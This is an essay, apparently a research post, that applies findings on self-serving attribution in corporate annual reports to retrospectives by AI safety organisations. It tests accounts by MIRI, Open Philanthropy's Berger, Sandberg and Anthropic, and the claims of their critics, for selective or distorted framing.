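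A chief executive may write such a letter to protect their job. But a self-serving account may also be sincere, because executives choose plans they expect to work and so look for an outside cause when one fails. Bettman and Weitz's data did not clearly favour either explanation. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, found the same pattern in 208 reports from Singapore and concluded that the way managers process information explained it better than motive did.

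Accepting blame can be self-serving too. In a 1984 study, Salancik and Meindl compared 18 American companies over 18 years and found that those with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad years more often than stable companies did. They argued that managers of the unstable companies had little real control and wanted to look as though they had more. When these managers blamed outside events, they also announced executive changes, which implied that somebody was dealing with the problem.

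Whether accepting blame helps a company is less clear. In Salancik and Meindl's data, unstable companies that took credit for good results did better afterwards, but those that accepted blame for bad ones did worse. Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens found nearly the opposite for 1975 to 1995. Companies that blamed poor results on things within their control had 14 to 19 percent better stock performance the next year than companies that blamed uncontrollable causes, the magazine *CFO* reported. *Honesty can keep companies' stock prices up during hard times* (2015) describes a University of Missouri study in which share prices stopped falling at companies that accepted blame and had a plan, but kept falling for a year at companies that blamed others. These studies don't prove that the admissions helped, because managers may be readier to accept blame when they already know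 how to recover. But an organisation that admits a mistake and has a plan isn't necessarily acting against its own interest.

Organisations that blame circumstances are sometimes right, as an airline may be when it blames fuel prices. In *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, Gong, Hao and Wang (2024) estimated how often each company would be expected to cite outside causes, given how closely its results had followed the economy or its industry. They called that amount "credible" and the remainder "strategic". Managers of poorly performing companies used more of both. When managers used more strategic explanations, their pay depended less on the company's results.

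There are too few retrospectives on AI alignment for a calculation like this, but the reasoning still applies. If an organisation blames an outside cause, readers can check whether records from the time support that explanation.

### Six tests

The research suggests six questions to ask of a retrospective:

1. Does it match what the organisation wrote and did at the time?
2. Did the admissions cost the author anything, such as money, staff or reputation?
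3. Does the author credit success to the organisation and blame failure on circumstances?
4. Was the organisation raising money when it published the account?
5. What did the author leave out?
6. Do the admissions support what the organisation is doing now?

The questions about cost, fundraising and current strategy show whether the author had something to gain by distorting the account, but not that the author did so. To establish that, readers need a conflict with the record, an important omission, or an explanation that the author had reason to know was one-sided.

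Suppose, using made-up numbers, that half of all retrospectives are seriously distorted and that 90% of the distorted ones support the organisation's current strategy. Perhaps 60% of the accurate ones do too, because organisations usually base their strategy on what they think they have learned. If an account supports the current strategy, the probability that it is distorted then rises only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that 40% of distorted accounts contradict the record in the author's favour on an important point, and that 5% of accurate ones do so by accident. If an account contains such a contradiction, the probability rises from 50% to about 89%.

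### The tests applied

The first table covers possible evidence of distortion in MIRI's two updates, the 2021 reply in an online discussion, Berger's letter, Anders Sandberg's history of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Anthropic's 2023 essay on its views.

| Account | Match with the record | Causes given | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2020 | Good: MIRI had stated the project's aim in 2018 and its disappointment in 2019 | Open: MIRI's own execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory | The 2016 machine learning agenda and most details of the failed research |
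| Reply for MIRI, 2021 | Mixed: a 2008 blog post supports the admission about forecasts, but the claim that MIRI expected its search to fail dates from after the failure | A wrong forecast by Yudkowsky, and a research bet with long odds | When Yudkowsky changed his mind |
| MIRI, January 2024 | Mixed: the dates are right, but "engineering-heavy" gives little idea of what the 2017 research was for | Mostly the difficulty of alignment and other researchers' choice of topics | The 2016 agenda and the three possible causes of failure |
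| Berger, March 2026 | Mixed: grants did begin in 2015, but his description fits the early spending poorly | Successes come from early bets, and the slow start from the state of the technology | The grants to OpenAI and MIRI, and Karnofsky's years of doubt |
| Sandberg, 2024 | Good: the institute was hiring safety researchers by 2011 | Success from good judgement, and closure partly from the institute's own neglect of university politics | Whether his colleagues expected neural networks to succeed |
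| Anthropic, March 2023 | Good from 2018 onwards, but what the founders noticed in the mid-2010s is hard to check | Success from noticing the effects of scale early | Whether training GPT-3 was a mistake |

The second table covers what each author stood to gain or lose.

| Account | Cost of the admissions | Raising money? | Support for current strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2020 | High: its largest project had failed and it had no replacement | No formal campaign, but it welcomed donations | Weak: MIRI had not yet settled on a strategy |
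| Reply for MIRI, 2021 | Moderate: it conceded a poor forecast by MIRI's founder to a critic | No | Strong: MIRI's pessimism about neural networks stayed intact |
| MIRI, January 2024 | Low: MIRI shared the blame with the whole field | No, but it was recruiting | Strong: slow research was a reason to work on policy |
| Berger, March 2026 | Low: he followed his admissions with news of faster action | Yes, and it was hiring about 70 people | Strong: early bets that paid off are a reason to make more |
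| Sandberg, 2024 | Low: the institute had already closed | No | None: only reputations were left to protect |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Low: admitting to past doubts makes the founders' success look harder won | No direct appeal, but the company needed investors and customers | Strong: the history supports building large models |

Sandberg's report is a useful comparison because he had no organisation left to fund. He still wrote that events had partly vindicated his colleagues, which suggests that people describe their past favourably even when they have no money to gain.

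### MIRI's two updates

MIRI's admission in December 2020 was damaging by the standard of the Missouri study, because MIRI accepted that its project had failed and had no plan to replace it. Some of the staff who had worked on the research were leaving. If MIRI had wanted only to reassure people, it could have waited until it had a new plan to announce.

The timing reduced the financial risk of MIRI's admission. MIRI had already received about $6.4 million that year, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million. Over two thirds of that income came from Open Philanthropy, which had doubted MIRI's research since 2016 and was unlikely to be shocked. MIRI held no winter fundraiser and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. It therefore did not have to ask the public for money while admitting failure, although the admission could still have affected future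 grants.

MIRI kept most of the failed research private, so outsiders can't tell whether "largely failed" is too harsh or too kind. This secrecy gave MIRI a chance to shape the story, but hiding this failure can't have been the motive, because MIRI had adopted the policy two years earlier. The admission is easy to believe because it is unflattering. It is harder to assess how much hope many of the staff still had in the underlying theory, because readers have only their word for it.

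The most convenient claim for MIRI in its 2020 update is that losing hope in its own approach had not made it less pessimistic about the alternatives. This is partly reasonable, since one project's failure doesn't make a different project more likely to succeed. But a team that has misjudged its own prospects should also be somewhat less confident in its judgement of other people's. MIRI's side maintained in 2021 that it had expected to fail all along, which would make this correction unnecessary, but MIRI had published no such forecast.

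Still, MIRI did not invent this pessimism to soften the news. Dewey had described it in 2017, and in 2018 Soares wrote that systems built like neural networks would be too opaque to align. The belief had become useful to MIRI, but because it was an old one, it is much weaker evidence of distortion than a new belief would be.

In a January 2024 update, MIRI used slow progress in research to argue for its new work on policy. The update resembles what Salancik and Meindl found in company reports, since MIRI blamed the wider field for much of the slow progress while introducing a new chief executive and a new strategy. But an organisation that had sincerely lost hope in research would probably have written much the same.

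The order of events favours the honest explanation. MIRI quoted a late-2021 statement by Yudkowsky that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and it made policy and communications its priority only in 2023. It did not oversell the new plan, which it thought very unlikely to succeed. It published Thiergart's dissent and the results of a poll in which the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. Outsiders can check that forecast later, unlike the vague probabilities MIRI published in 2017.

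The 2024 update's omission of the 2016 machine learning agenda, which spared MIRI an awkward question, is more troubling. But Bourgon was covering more than twenty years in a few sentences, and the agenda was never a secret. An outsider mentioned it in an online discussion, recalling that MIRI had given it a lower priority and that the people working on it had left. Deliberate concealment is therefore unlikely, though readers who relied on the update would still get the wrong impression.

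MIRI has more at stake in its view of alignment now than it did before it turned to policy. In the comments on the update, someone answering for MIRI wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time. Another commenter warned that MIRI could lose credibility if alignment appeared to progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real. MIRI's side replied that it also used other arguments, and that it wanted to make this one because it was true and central to its position. The answer was candid, but it means evidence of progress in alignment would now weaken MIRI's case for a halt. MIRI's later judgements of other people's research therefore warrant more caution than its 2020 admission.

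### Berger's letter and the missing grant

Of the six accounts, Berger's description of the first AI grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) comes closest to conflicting with the record. He wrote that because the field was so small, the organisation had "primarily funded talent pipelines and early-stage research centers". But by Richard Ngo's figures, more than two thirds of its AI safety money in 2017 went to OpenAI.

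Read charitably, Berger may have been counting grants rather than dollars, or he may have thought of OpenAI, then little more than a year old, as an early-stage research centre. In the second case his sentence is accurate, but he left out by far the largest example. Ngo calculated that this one grant made up more than a fifth of OpenAI's donations, relying on a press report that it had received only $133 million.

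The successes in the letter also don't show whether early bets usually pay off. Berger argued that early bets compound, citing the careers programme MATS and the campaign to build more housing, which both began small and did very well. Readers would also need to know about the small grants that came to nothing. If a funder makes 20 early grants and two succeed spectacularly, its chief executive can fill a letter with those two whether or not the other 18 did any good. The record of AI safety grants may well be excellent, but two successes aren't enough to establish that.

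The letter also comes close to the pattern in Bettman and Weitz's company reports. Berger attributed the slow start in technical grants to the state of the technology, then wrote that his team "rose to meet the urgency of the moment". Under Gong and colleagues' distinction, the outside cause is partly credible because the models had improved a great deal, but the staff shortage that Favaloro had already admitted was more within the organisation's control.

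Berger had plenty of reasons to present the past favourably. Coefficient Giving had more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than its main funder, and the team working with donors had grown from two people to ten. The claim that it "jumpstarted" AI safety appears in a list of its biggest wins that staff compiled for the change of name, and material of that kind naturally concentrates on successes.

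The evidence suggests that Berger's letter is selective but not dishonest. Counting from ChatGPT rather than AlexNet flatters Coefficient Giving, but ChatGPT is also the event that most readers know. Berger also seems fairly candid about himself. He disclosed his wife's job at MATS and conceded that others had made better forecasts. In a footnote, he gave a colleague who helped invent a malaria vaccine far more credit for it than he gave his organisation's later funding.

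### What the critics stand to gain

The same tests apply to critics of these organisations. Ngo works on agent foundations, and in his history of the field he praises it as the only kind of alignment research he considers reliably good to promote. He acknowledged that readers could see him as "talking my book", an expression for investors who recommend what they own. He answered that he had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, and had taken it up only two years earlier, because of the arguments he was now making.

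This is a good answer to the suspicion that his job produced his opinions, but it doesn't rule out that the job now affects how he weighs new evidence. His criticism had some downside for him, since he named former colleagues and described his own failures. But he published the history without first showing it to most of the people in it, so they couldn't correct his memory beforehand, though he invited corrections afterwards.

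Critics are also prone to bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. Ngo attributes much of what went wrong to fear, self-deception and a desire for prestige. These may have been real causes, but an outsider will find them more readily than a shortage of staff or good proposals, which insiders could see every day.

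Accurate figures can still favour the person who chooses them, as two descriptions of MIRI's funding show. Ngo emphasised that MIRI received less than 10% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2017, which makes the funder look neglectful. Open Philanthropy emphasised that its grant would cover about half of MIRI's budget, which makes it look generous.

Yudkowsky also has an interest. He has called it "a huge, huge mistake" that people did not spend more on alignment when the subject was "small and weird and unproven". MIRI fitted that description and would have been an obvious place to send the money. He could still be right, depending on what the extra money would have paid for.

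A critic's admission is the strongest evidence when it weakens the critic's own case, as when Wei Dai conceded that MIRI had more limited plans by 2016. A commenter who thinks MIRI should have studied neural networks more granted that its research had still been a reasonable bet for at least one team, in case deep learning failed. The commenter claimed to have always thought so, but added "perhaps not in public". Outsiders can't verify this claim or MIRI's claim that it had always expected its search to fail, because neither side published its estimate before the result was known.
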